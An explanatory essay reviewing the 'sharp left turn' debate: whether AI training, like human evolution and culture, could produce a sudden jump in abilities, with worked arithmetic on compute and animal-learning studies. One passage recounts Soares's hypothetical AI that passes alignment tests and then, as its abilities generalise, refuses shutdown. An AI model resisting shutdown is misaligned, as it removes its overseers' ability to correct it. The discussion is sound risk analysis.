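# Does Gradient Descent Leave a Stock of Lost Learning to Release?

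## Gradient descent, evolution and the rapid rise of human abilities

Developers train nearly all current AI models by gradient descent. A program measures how badly a model performs, works out which small changes to the numbers inside it would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats. Evolution by natural selection also produced capable minds, and since 2022 people who study the risks of AI have disagreed over how closely the two processes resemble each other. People with brains much like ours lived in Africa 100,000 years ago with stone tools, and their descendants have landed on the Moon. The disagreement matters because, if AI training could produce a similar jump, a model might acquire dangerous abilities before anyone had tested whether it would use them as its makers intended.

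### Weights, loss and a single step

The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, a number called its weight. Training changes the weights, and they persist from one use of the model to the next. The training program determines which way to change them using a measure of error called the loss, which training lowers. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for good outputs, and training raises the reward instead.

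The gradient is the slope of the loss: how steeply the loss rises or falls as a weight increases. One step of gradient descent applies a short rule to every weight:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Take a model with a single weight that multiplies its input by that weight to predict an answer. Its only training example has an input of 2 and a right answer of 6, so the ideal weight is 3. Training starts with the weight at 0. The model predicts 0, and if the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 36. The gradient is −24, so raising the weight would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0 − 0.05 × (−24) = 1.2. The model now predicts 2.4, and the loss has dropped to 12.96. The second step moves the weight from 1.2 to 1.92, the third moves it from 1.92 to about 2.35, and each step removes 40% of the remaining error.

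The rule computes each new weight by adjusting the old one, so every step starts from the result of all the steps before it, and none goes back to zero. A later step can undo part of an earlier one, but only where that lowers the loss on the data then in use.

With real data the path is less direct. Google's *Linear regression*, a page from a beginners' course, trains a model with two adjustable numbers to predict a car's fuel economy from how heavy it is, using seven cars. Five updates reduce the loss from 303.71 to 42.17. The main weight rises from 0 to 3.40, although its best value is −5.44, which is negative because heavier cars travel fewer miles per gallon. Each step uses only the slope at the current point, so early steps can lower the loss while moving a weight away from its final value.

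Large models are trained by the same rule, but with billions of weights. The first stage, pre-training, exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning. The whole process, from starting weights to finished model, is called a training run. Developers can also transfer abilities between models by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", and they can keep adjusting a model's weights after its release.

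### Learning that leaves the weights alone

The weights of a finished model normally stay fixed, or "frozen", when a person asks it a question. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that most designs have no long-term memory that the model could edit. Yet a model can get better at a task during a conversation. When given a few English words with their Chinese translations, then a new English word, it picks up the pattern. This is called in-context learning, and it involves no gradient steps.

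The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. It describes an outer loop, in which training slowly shapes the weights, and an inner loop, in which the trained model adapts to the examples in its prompt, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 tests. As models grew, scores rose faster with such examples than without them, so the outer loop was producing models that learned better in the inner loop. Researchers don't yet agree on what the inner loop consists of. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists attempts to explain it as Bayesian inference, linear regression and even a form of gradient descent.

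A model's context window is the text it can take into account while answering. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives a maximum of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for recent Claude models. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The guide also warns that accuracy falls as the window fills.

When a session ends, the contents of the context window are normally lost and the weights are unchanged. Software can carry some information into a later session. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives the example of a user who states a preference on a Tuesday. The model writes a note, and on Thursday the software puts the note into a new conversation, but the rest of Tuesday's session does not reach the new window. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a long review of the dispute, the AI safety and neuroscience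 researcher Steven Byrnes considers this sort of learning far more limited than a change to the weights.

### What death erases

Evolution works on genomes. A genome directs the growth of an animal's body, including its brain, and animals that leave more offspring pass on more copies of their genes. The brain learns from experience throughout the animal's life, but this within-lifetime learning is not written into the genome. A skill an animal learns can help it breed, but its young inherit the genes that built a good learner and have to learn the skill again themselves.

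In a species whose young never meet their parents, each generation therefore learns an enormous amount and passes none of it on. The generational loss, meaning the share of within-lifetime learning that is lost when animals die, is then 100%. The loss is smaller where the young can watch, copy or listen to their elders. Once enough is passed on for each generation to build on what the last one learned, knowledge grows over time, which is called cultural accumulation.

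Suppose each generation relearns whatever reaches it, discovers one more unit of knowledge, and loses a fixed share of its knowledge in passing it on. If the loss is 100%, every generation dies holding one unit. If the loss is smaller, the amount held climbs towards a ceiling, which is the amount a generation discovers divided by the share lost. The ceiling is two units at a loss of 50%, ten at 10% and a hundred at 1%. At a loss of 10%, the tenth generation already holds about 6.5 units. The example is simplified, since for real learners relearning takes up time that could go to discovery. Brains never improve in this example, so all of the gain comes from losing less knowledge between generations.

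An overhang is a stock of unused resources that a single change could quickly put to use. The learning that brains lost at death formed an overhang, though the stock was the learning capacity of living brains, since nobody could recover what the dead had known. Brains in every generation learned at full speed and lacked only a way to pass on the results.

Byrnes compares the genome to the code that defines an AI model and its training procedure, learning within a lifetime to the training itself, and an adult's thought and action to the trained model in use. On this reading, evolution corresponds at most to researchers searching over a handful of settings, such as the step size, and gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime. The best-known version of the argument from human evolution to AI instead compares gradient descent to natural selection.

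### The sharp left turn

That argument comes from two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities carry over to situations far outside its training. Such a system could master physics, bioengineering and psychology without explicit training for its most skilled feats, much as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He predicts that its alignment, the fit between what it pursues and what its makers wanted it to pursue, will fail to carry over at the same moment. Soares called this event a "sharp left turn".

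His central illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever raised inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an individual's success in getting copies of its genes into later generations, through its own offspring and those of its relatives. This process gave apes hunger and a liking for sex. Those drives served fitness well enough in the apes' surroundings, and no ape had a concept of fitness. Their human descendants eventually learned to reason about fitness, but did not adopt it as their goal. They kept enjoying good food, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

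Soares applies the pattern to an imaginary company called OpenMind. Its engineers train an AI in video games and simulations to follow goals stated in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The AI does well on every test, and the engineers conclude that alignment was easy. Its abilities then spread to situations unlike those in training, where it still avoids errors of reasoning but is no longer willing to accept shutdown.

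Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) offers a reason why one property would carry over and the other fail, which in his view applies to both natural selection and gradient descent. A false belief leads to false predictions, and reality "hits back" at those, so any training process pushes a system towards accurate ways of thinking. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that matches the intended one on every training case but departs from it elsewhere. Soares similarly argues that many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think well, but that those lessons don't determine which goals the thinking serves.

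Speed makes the problem worse. In Yudkowsky's account, human behaviour diverged from genetic fitness only some time after farming began, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year expansion. It diverged when technology, including contraception, arrived in a burst that was very fast by the standards of natural selection, and many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed together. He expects a fast gain in AI abilities to make a model's safeguards fail together in the same way. Since a sufficiently capable misaligned system could kill everyone, its developers would have no second attempt.

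The prediction does not require an AI to redesign itself. Soares notes that humans far surpassed other animals without being able to rebuild their own brains. He has in mind a level of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack.

Soares and Yudkowsky both anticipated the objection that the rapid rise in human abilities had special causes. Soares mentions critics who attribute it to the invention of culture, which AI systems would have from the start, and he does not argue the point further. Yudkowsky imagines readers objecting that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck" than evolution. He answers that they neglect the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence.

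That answer is weaker than it sounds. One case can show that a jump is possible but not which of its features caused the jump, and a forecast for AI depends on knowing the cause. The human story also combines the claim that abilities outrun alignment with the claim that they do so suddenly, and the first could be true without the second. Yudkowsky's point about reality hitting back supports the first claim, and would hold even if no species had ever made a sudden leap, but it leaves the question of speed open. To argue for suddenness, Soares can also appeal to the general lessons of good thinking, which he pictures as a well that a system slides into once training has pushed it far enough, but humans are the only known example of such a slide.

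Quintin Pope (2023) argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities jumped for a reason that doesn't apply to AI training. In his account, people learned a vast amount within their lifetimes, but this learning was lost when they died until culture let them pass some of it on. If he is right, the human example gives no reason to expect one great leap in AI abilities, and developers could probably test alignment step by step as abilities grow. Otherwise, the first serious test of alignment may come all at once, in a system that nobody can correct any longer.

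## The argument that training discards too little to release a jump

Pope published his essay in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later gave it first prize in a contest for essays about AI. He argues only that AI training lacks the cause of the human jump. He does not predict that AI progress will be slow.

### From wasted learning to a jump

Pope begins with an animal species that has no culture. In each generation, brains undergo billions of small changes that disappear at death, while natural selection only slightly shifts the mix of traits. Humans reduce this loss by teaching the young. Pope likens this teaching to distillation, because the old give the young better material to learn from than raw experience would.

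He adds that brains learn far faster than genomes change, and that brains improved smoothly as they grew larger or more efficient. On this account, nothing sudden happened inside the learner, whereas Soares expects a sudden jump to come from the mind itself as it reaches some level of general intelligence.

To reproduce the human jump, an AI developer would have to train a model from scratch for billions of steps, note how well it did, delete it, adjust the starting settings very slightly and begin again with a new model. Pope accepts that this procedure would lead to a sharp left turn as soon as the models found a way to pass on what they learned to their successors. To match evolution fully, the developer would also have to train the models on a loss that did not include human values, and never step in to correct them. Real developers instead put much of their computing into one large model,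 in which every step starts from the result of the last. Pope regards this as the best known way to gain ability on a given budget, and concludes that AI developers "already figured out" the trick that culture gave to humans.

Pope concludes that if we understand why human abilities jumped, and if that cause is absent from AI development, then human evolution gives us no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. Biologists and archaeologists can judge whether culture explains the human jump. Arithmetic can partly check the claim that AI training wastes little, and Pope's calculation for humans provides a comparison.

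### Two updates a second

Pope assumes that a generation lasts 20 years and that a brain makes two updates, or small changes in what it has learned, per second. One brain therefore makes about 1.26 billion updates per generation, which Pope gives as 1.2 billion, while natural selection makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture still gains about 126,000 updates for each one the genome gains. Pope rounds this to 100,000.

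The calculation multiplies three numbers:

culture's speed relative to genes = brain updates per generation × share passed on × value of one brain update

The value of a brain update here is the number of evolutionary steps it is worth. Pope sets it at one or more because he thinks the brain is probably the stronger learning system. He offers no measurement, and the assumption is far from obvious. A brain update reflects half a second of one individual's experience, while an evolutionary step reflects the whole lives of everyone in the population and can change the frequency of many genes at once. On the other hand, Pope counts the updates of only one brain. A generation has many brains, and their discoveries add up wherever people learn different things.

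Varying the three numbers shows how much depends on each:

| Brain updates | Share passed on | Value of one update, in evolutionary steps | Culture's speed relative to genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two a second | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 126,000 times |
| One a minute | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1,050 times |
| Two a second | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,260 times |
| Two a second | 1 in 10,000 | 1/1,000 | 126 times |
| Two a second | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1.3 times |
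| Two a second | 1 in 10,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 0.13 times |
| Two a second | All | 1 | 1.26 billion times |

Culture stays well ahead even if brains update much more slowly or people pass on much less. With Pope's other numbers unchanged, it loses its lead only if a brain update is worth less than about 1/126,000 of an evolutionary step. It is hard to say how safe that margin is, because there is no agreed way to compare the two units.

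The figure of 100,000 is also hard to take literally. If culture had run 100,000 times faster than genes for the past 100,000 years, it would have matched ten billion years of genetic evolution, more than twice the age of the Earth. Either culture reached that speed only recently, or a typical brain update is worth much less than Pope supposes. His figure is best treated as an illustration of how large the gap could be.

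In a later reply to a critic, Pope uses a larger figure, and speaks of culture releasing about nine orders of magnitude (a factor of a billion) of better-used learning power. This matches the last row of the table, where people pass on everything they learn. The billion is therefore the size of the overhang, while 100,000 is how fast culture could draw on it through a channel that lost 9,999 parts in every 10,000. Which figure is closer to the truth matters little for the comparison with AI, because even a gain of 126 times would be a great leap if it came all at once. The comparison depends on whether AI training has any similar stock of lost learning.

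### The most that a new channel could add

Pope does not write his argument as a formula, but it has a simple one. Suppose learners acquire an amount L in one round, and a share f of it lasts into the next. The amount that lasts is f × L. A perfect new channel would preserve all of L, so it would multiply the lasting amount by:

L / (f × L) = 1/f

No channel can exceed this limit, because learners cannot pass on more than they have learned. If one part in 10,000 of what they learn lasts, a perfect channel gains at most a factor of 10,000. If half lasts, it gains at most a factor of 2, and if 90% lasts, only 1.11. In a species without culture, f is close to zero, so the possible gain is enormous. Pope in effect claims that f is close to one for gradient descent, which writes the result of every step into the weights. He has since allowed that AI training is "not perfectly efficient", but he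 sees no comparably large overhang in it that anyone could easily exploit.

The 1/f limit assumes that nothing else changes, which may not hold in practice. Learners who inherit more may also learn faster, which raises L itself. Losses can also recur, and the limit applies only to a single hand-over, so the gain over many hand-overs can be much larger. In the earlier example, each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and loses half of its total in passing it on, which keeps the total from exceeding two units. A perfect channel doubles what reaches the next generation, as the formula predicts, but it also removes that ceiling, so knowledge grows indefinitely.

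Recurring losses of learning can also compound over the many steps of a single training run. If each step erased 1% of what the model had learned before, only about one part in 23,000 of its earliest learning would survive 1,000 steps. Gradient descent doesn't erase at random, because it undoes earlier changes only where that lowers the loss on the current data. Still, f has to describe what remains at the end of the run, so we can't infer its value just from the fact that each step goes into the weights.

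The value of f also depends on what counts as learning. It is high almost by definition if learning means only the changes that gradient descent makes to the weights, but it could be far lower if learning includes everything a model works out in its context window while answering. Pope's essay is mostly about changes to the weights, which are most clearly lost at the end of a run, when the developer moves on to a new model.

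### Starting each model afresh

Developers usually begin a large new model with fresh weights, so the learning stored in the old model's weights does not carry over. Pope concedes this but replies that training each leading model takes several times more computation than training the one before it. Recovering all the learning from older runs would therefore add little, he argues.

The sum is easy to do. Call the compute of the current run 1, and suppose compute grows r-fold from each run to the next. The previous run then used 1/r, the one before it 1/r², and so on. All earlier runs together used:

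1/r + 1/r² + 1/r³ + … = 1/(r − 1)

*Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. With one run a year, r is 5, and the earlier runs together used a quarter as much compute as the current one. Perfect reuse would therefore add the equivalent of 25% to the current run's compute. At this growth rate, developers add that much in about seven weeks anyway.

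The result depends heavily on r. If a developer trains two models a year at the same yearly growth, compute grows by a factor of only 2.24 from one run to the next, and the earlier runs together use 81% as much compute as the current one. With four models a year, the earlier runs use about twice as much as the current one. OpenAI historically raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, and at that rate all the earlier generations together use 1% as much as the current one.

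According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI then probably broke its pattern by training GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, because new post-training methods gave better returns and were easier to apply to a smaller model. When this happens, the previous run alone is larger than the current one, and Pope's reason for ignoring old runs fails. Epoch gives a rough example in which the new methods match a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, using only $20 million and $2 million. A developer who switched to the new methods would leave behind a run that cost about nine times as much as its replacement.

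Other leading models besides GPT-5 also grew slowly in compute. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which implies growth of at most 1.55 times a year. With one training run a year, the earlier runs would together have used at least 1.8 times as much compute as the current one. The gain from perfect reuse could therefore easily be several times Pope's implied figure, but even the ninefold case is tiny compared with a factor of 100,000.

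All these sums also treat compute as learning, which exaggerates the possible gain. Successive models train on much of the same text, so the new model will learn much of what the old one knew anyway. Developers already recover part of the rest by using a large model to produce training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the compute that trained the larger model should count towards the smaller one's total. If it should, part of the old run is kept even though the weights are replaced.

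### Experiments and final runs

Before a large training run, developers test designs and settings on many smaller models. These trials are the closest parallel in AI development to evolution's lost generations, because developers compare the results and carry forward their conclusions about which settings work best, but not the models' weights.

Pope also doubted that there was much to recover from the compute spent on tuning a model. He guessed that OpenAI used less compute in total to tune GPT-4's design and training than it used in the final run, not orders of magnitude more. He cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which describes predicting some aspects of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. A developer would have to train at least 1,000 such models to use as much compute as the final run.

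Later estimates suggest a different balance. Epoch AI used press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, and $1 billion on research compute whose cost the company was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, which makes the research bill $2 billion and the total for research and development $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the released models' final training runs. For GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 specialised chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Even at the top of every range, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total.

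In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The last column below shows all other research and development spending divided by spending on final runs.

| Company and period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Other spending, relative to final runs |
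|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 times |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 times |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 times |

These figures don't directly refute Pope's guess about GPT-4, which OpenAI trained before 2024. "Other spending" also covers much more than tuning, including basic research, producing synthetic data, unreleased models and preparation for later ones. Denain and Wu add that they measured money, not compute. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the ratio in compute is probably lower. The OpenAI figures are also less reliable because they come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year.

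Even so, Pope's guess, taken as a general rule, would have been wrong for all three companies. The larger claim, that training discards too little to release a jump, holds up better. If 9.6% of OpenAI's compute went into the models it kept, the formula gives a possible gain of 1/0.096, or about tenfold. That is substantial, but developers whose compute grows fivefold a year achieve it in about 17 months. By Pope's figures, evolution's overhang was 10,000 to 100 million times larger.

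Tenfold is also a generous upper limit, because the experimental models' knowledge would mostly duplicate what the final model learns. Companies run experiments to find out how to train the final model, and those findings do carry over. A hundredfold gain would require ten companies of OpenAI's size to pool every experiment and every final run, with no two models learning the same thing. That would be worth about three years of ordinary growth, which would be a real jump if it happened in a month, but the assumptions are extreme.

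Some pooling does take place. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models, apparently to train its own models. A company that copies this way benefits from experiments it didn't pay for, but this mainly helps companies that are behind catch up.

Compute may have shifted further from final runs to experiments since 2024. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2025 at about $9 billion, even though the final run of GPT-5 was probably smaller than that of GPT-4.5. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use of its models. Anthropic does not disclose the split between training and research, so outsiders cannot calculate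 its ratio of experiments to final runs. If final runs fell to 1% of research compute, the possible gain at a single company would rise to a hundredfold, and Pope's argument would be noticeably weaker.

### Two routes that Pope leaves open

The 1/f limit applies to existing learning that goes to waste, not to how much faster learning itself could become. Pope describes two ways AI progress might speed up sharply. AIs could contribute to AI research, and progress would then accelerate at about the point where they contributed more than humans. Or AIs could seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. His example is an AI that tries to improve at bioengineering by setting up a very fast cycle of collecting and analysing biological data.

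He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the existing one. He also thinks developers could test the effects on alignment in advance, since weaker versions of both already exist. He considers improving training data the riskier of the two, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its design, and repeated cycles could shift those values away from what humans want.

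In his later reply, Pope describes how a model could improve its own data. A developer trains a model, samples many of its outputs and scores them with a classifier, meaning any method of telling better outputs from worse ones. The classifier can be a person, another model or a program that runs the model's code and checks the result. The developer then trains the next model on the high-scoring outputs and repeats the cycle.

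The process goes furthest where the scoring is reliable. The rules of chess always determine who won, and a computer can check a mathematical proof. In most other fields, Pope argues, the scores eventually stop matching real quality, and the improvement stops. There is no quick, dependable way to test which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better. This is a reason to expect gains in some fields before others, but it is separate from the argument about lost learning and could fail even if everything he says about evolution is correct.

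### Whether a known cause makes history uninformative

The most detailed criticism of the essay is Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He thinks both of Pope's routes repeat the mechanisms of human culture. AIs that do AI research resemble humans who work out how to train other humans, and AIs that seek out data resemble humans who prepare lessons for their children. If culture caused a jump the first time, he sees no reason to rule out another.

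In his reply, Pope rates the similarity as low for AI research and moderate for training data. He points out that humans could not redesign their own brains, so they never had the feedback loop that AIs would have if they improved AI designs. But that difference hardly makes a jump less likely. His better argument is that culture produced such a large jump because of the overhang behind it, and that improving an AI's training data would not release a comparable stock of lost learning.

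Mowshowitz has a good response to that. He asks what would happen if an AI could do a human researcher's work at machine speed and in many copies at once. Development might then accelerate by orders of magnitude without any stock of lost learning. In the formula, L would grow while f stayed the same. Pope expects a smaller acceleration, but he can't show that from his argument about evolution. Estimating the size of the effect requires evidence about AI research itself.

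Mowshowitz thinks that such an acceleration, with vast superintelligence arriving within years, would be enough to count as a sharp left turn. Pope answers that the term also requires alignment to collapse, and that AI progress could be very fast without that happening.

Their deeper disagreement is about evidence. Mowshowitz objects that if knowing the cause of a historical case made it irrelevant, people would have to give up most arguments from history. He asks readers to imagine that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and that humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness throughout. He argues that anyone who learned this would surely worry less about AI. He reasons that the actual history must raise the expectation of a jump, since the imagined one would lower it.

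Pope replies in terms of likelihoods, meaning how probable an observation would be if a given hypothesis were true. The hypothesis here is that there are general features of learning systems that cause sharp left turns. Bayes' rule gives the effect of observing the human jump:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the jump if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the jump if it is false)

Suppose someone initially gives the hypothesis a 20% chance and thinks the human jump would be almost certain (99.9%) if it were true. If the jump would have had only a 1% chance otherwise, the fact that it happened raises the 20% to 96%. Pope understands Soares's reasoning this way, but Pope himself thinks culture and the overhang would have produced the jump in any case. If the jump would have had a 95% chance without the hypothesis being true, the 20% rises only to 21%. If that chance were 50%, it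 would rise to 33%.

The same numbers support part of Mowshowitz's thought experiment. If humans had never made a jump, that outcome would have had a probability of 0.1% if the hypothesis were true and 5% if it were false. The 20% would then have fallen to about 0.5%. So the imagined history would be powerful evidence against a general tendency, while the real history is only slight evidence for one, because a jump was to be expected either way. Pope comes close to this point when he says that the imagined world is nearly impossible and would break almost all his models. "No evidence" is still too strong, but "very little" would be accurate if he is right about culture.

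Pope also explains the point with causal graphs, diagrams of what causes what. Evolution and AI development share some causes, for instance that a stronger learning process that runs for longer makes more progress. In AI development, this principle implies that larger training runs will keep producing better models, as they have so far. In human evolution, it combines with a cause that AI lacks, the sudden release of learning that used to die with each generation, and the two together imply a jump. The human jump therefore supports the shared principle, but that principle has no alarming consequences for AI. Pope rejects attempts to rescue the comparison by treating programmers as the counterpart of evolution, arguing that quite different causes guide their choices.

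He had made the same point in his essay with an imaginary car company whose vehicles exploded because its owners, insane clowns from space, used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers could learn nothing from this about the safety of their own cars. Mowshowitz replied that if such a company had come to dominate the market, that would be valuable information about how far to trust companies in general. Mowshowitz's answer works because companies do share habits and incentives, and it shows how hard it is to be sure that two cases have no relevant cause in common.

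After reading the reply, Mowshowitz accepted that he had interpreted Pope's claim more broadly than Pope intended. He also accepted that if the human jump was bound to happen for known reasons, people should discuss those reasons instead of citing the jump. But he did not see why a comparison with AI should require an overhang of nine orders of magnitude rather than a smaller advantage of the inner learner over the outer process. He added that individual people often behave in new ways once they gain new knowledge or opportunities, and he counts these changes as small left turns.

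The objection about nine orders of magnitude has some force. A hundredfold jump could be dangerous, and Pope's reasoning gives no basis for setting the threshold for concern at a billionfold. But his argument is protected because the amounts of waste he discusses in AI, even after correction, mostly allow gains of tenfold or less. The likelihoods are harder to defend with arithmetic. Pope can dismiss the human jump as evidence only if he is confident that culture and a huge stock of lost learning were enough to cause it. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit disputes that history because many other animals also pass on information outside their genes, and none of them made a similar jump.

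## What human and animal culture shows about lost learning

Kulveit considers Pope's history of the human jump somewhere between speculative and wrong, and lists many ways animals pass on information other than through genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and some parents teach. Mothers pass on microbes, hormones and chemical marks that affect how genes work. Beavers leave behind dams that shape the lives of later beavers.

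Kulveit argues that evolution kept finding ways to pass on information because doing so is so useful, so it would be surprising if it had missed an enormous gain of this kind. He also points to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. About 10% of the neurons in two areas of the monkey brain behave this way, which suggests to him that monkeys already have a wide channel for copying behaviour. If so, something other than a narrow channel must explain why monkeys have so little culture.

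The list weakens Pope's claim less than its length suggests, because the claim concerns what brains learn. Hormones and microbes influence offspring, but they can't pass on a way of opening nuts that a mother worked out during her life. The routes that matter are imitation, teaching and, to some extent, altered surroundings. Mirror neurons show that a monkey's brain registers what others do, but not how much the monkey learns by watching. Even so, imitation and teaching are common enough among animals to raise the question of why only humans made a jump.

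### A new search, or a single discovery

Kulveit suggests that some other change made learning from others more valuable, and that humans then evolved to do more of it. One candidate is culture, which he regards as a second evolutionary process that works on practices and ideas instead of genes. A practice spreads if each person who has it passes it to more than one other person on average. Once some practices met that condition, many brains were in effect searching together for useful ones, and the search continued after individuals died. It was faster than genetic evolution, and its discoveries included trade between specialists and the use of fire, which let people spend less energy on digestion. Another candidate is symbolic language, an invention that would let people make better use of every channel they already had.

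Kulveit uses a toy example to show how a discovery could cause a jump with no change in the channel. In a fantasy world, any human ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. The string holds as much information as 16 typed characters, so it is easy to pass on but very hard to find among the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings of that length. Nothing happens until somebody stumbles on it. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 then has the spell, and the ratio of those who have it to those who don't grows by half in each generation. The spell's users become a majority after 23 generations, or 460 years if a generation lasts 20 years.

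We cannot tell which story is true from the abilities of living people. Kulveit estimates that human genes have spent about ten thousand generations adapting to a world shaped by culture, so children's unusual capacity to absorb knowledge may be a result of culture rather than what started it. He compares the mistake of assuming that this capacity started culture to explaining chihuahuas by supposing that their ancestors had an overhang of loyalty and harmlessness.

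### Raising the level without raising the slope

Pope answers that the animal channels already carry roughly as much as they can. A full channel gives each generation the same head start over what genes alone would provide, which raises the level of knowledge but not how much it grows from one generation to the next. In humans, Pope argues, the amount passed on can keep increasing, so the speed at which brains learn does affect that growth.

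In a simple model, genes add one unit of knowledge per generation, and each generation's brains discover another 100. The young learn as much from their elders as the channel between them can carry, and the rest is lost when the elders die.

| Generation | Knowledge with no channel | With a channel limited to 300 units | With an unlimited channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 10 | 110 | 410 | 1,010 |
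| 100 | 200 | 500 | 10,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,400 | 101,000 |

The limited channel puts animals 300 units ahead from the fourth generation onwards. After that they gain one unit per generation, the same as they would with no channel. Without the limit, they would gain 101 per generation. So a species can have real culture and still lose nearly everything its later generations discover, which means that animal imitation doesn't refute Pope.

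But the numbers in the limited column fit Kulveit's view equally well. Suppose the channel is unlimited, but animals of this kind can only ever discover 400 units because they can't come up with the idea needed to go further. The fourth generation holds all 400, and from then on only genes add anything. Total knowledge in every generation is the same as with the limited channel. A wider channel would release a jump only if the old one was full, whereas animals that had run out of discoveries would need a new idea to restart growth.

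Kulveit rejects the claim that the channels are full because he thinks imitation could carry more than an animal's brain can learn. In his view, animals pass on little because the drawbacks of passing on more would outweigh the benefits. He compares symbolic language to a modem. Putting one at each end of a telephone line lets the line carry far more data than a voice call uses, without any change to the wire. Humans have taught apes some sign language, which suggests to Kulveit that ape brains had room for symbolic language, though apes never invented it. Researchers dispute how much of a language those apes learned, so this example is limited evidence.

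In a later exchange, Pope said that his argument requires an overhang to be necessary for the human jump, but not sufficient. Other conditions may have mattered, such as living on land or paying enough attention to other members of the species. This makes his claim easier to defend, but Kulveit objects that it also makes the claim vaguer. If an overhang can be any unused resource, he asks, does the energy stored in wood count as one? The objection is a good one because Pope's case about AI depends on the overhang having been lost learning in particular, which is what he says AI training lacks.

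### Skills that animals learn but do not invent

Experiments can help to distinguish a full channel from a shortage of ideas. If researchers supply an idea that the animals don't come up with themselves, and the animals then learn it from each other, the channel wasn't full.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bumblebees a box with sugar solution under a lid. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab that turned the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. Even the bees trained as demonstrators pushed the blue tab only after the researchers put a temporary reward beneath it. The researchers then paired 15 untrained bees with demonstrators for at most 13.3 hours each. Five learned to open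 the box without ever receiving a reward for pushing the blue tab.

The evidence on apes matters more to Pope, because some researchers doubt that apes copy know-how at all. Under their "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, each ape works out a technique for itself, and other apes at most draw its attention to the right place or object. If that were true, our closest relatives would pass almost none of the know-how they acquired to the next generation.

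van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested the hypothesis on 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. A machine released food if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open while inserting the ball, and pushed it shut. No chimpanzee managed this in three months, though each group once broke off the machine's lid and ate the peanuts inside. The researchers then trained one female in each group and ran 39 two-hour sessions per group. Fourteen of the other 64 chimpanzees learned the skill, all after watching at least nine successes. The order in which they learned fitted a model of learning by observation far better than a model in which each learned alone. One weakness is that a theft cost the researchers many of their recordings from the first three months, so the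 claim that no animal succeeded rests partly on what they saw themselves.

In both experiments, humans supplied the idea and the animals passed it on. The animals had the capacity to transmit more, and invention was scarcer than transmission, as Kulveit would expect. But transmission was also unreliable. A chimpanzee named Renate watched 406 successes without ever operating the machine, while Rachel watched nine and went on to operate it 926 times. Neither experiment tested whether the animals could improve on what they had learned, which is necessary for knowledge to accumulate.

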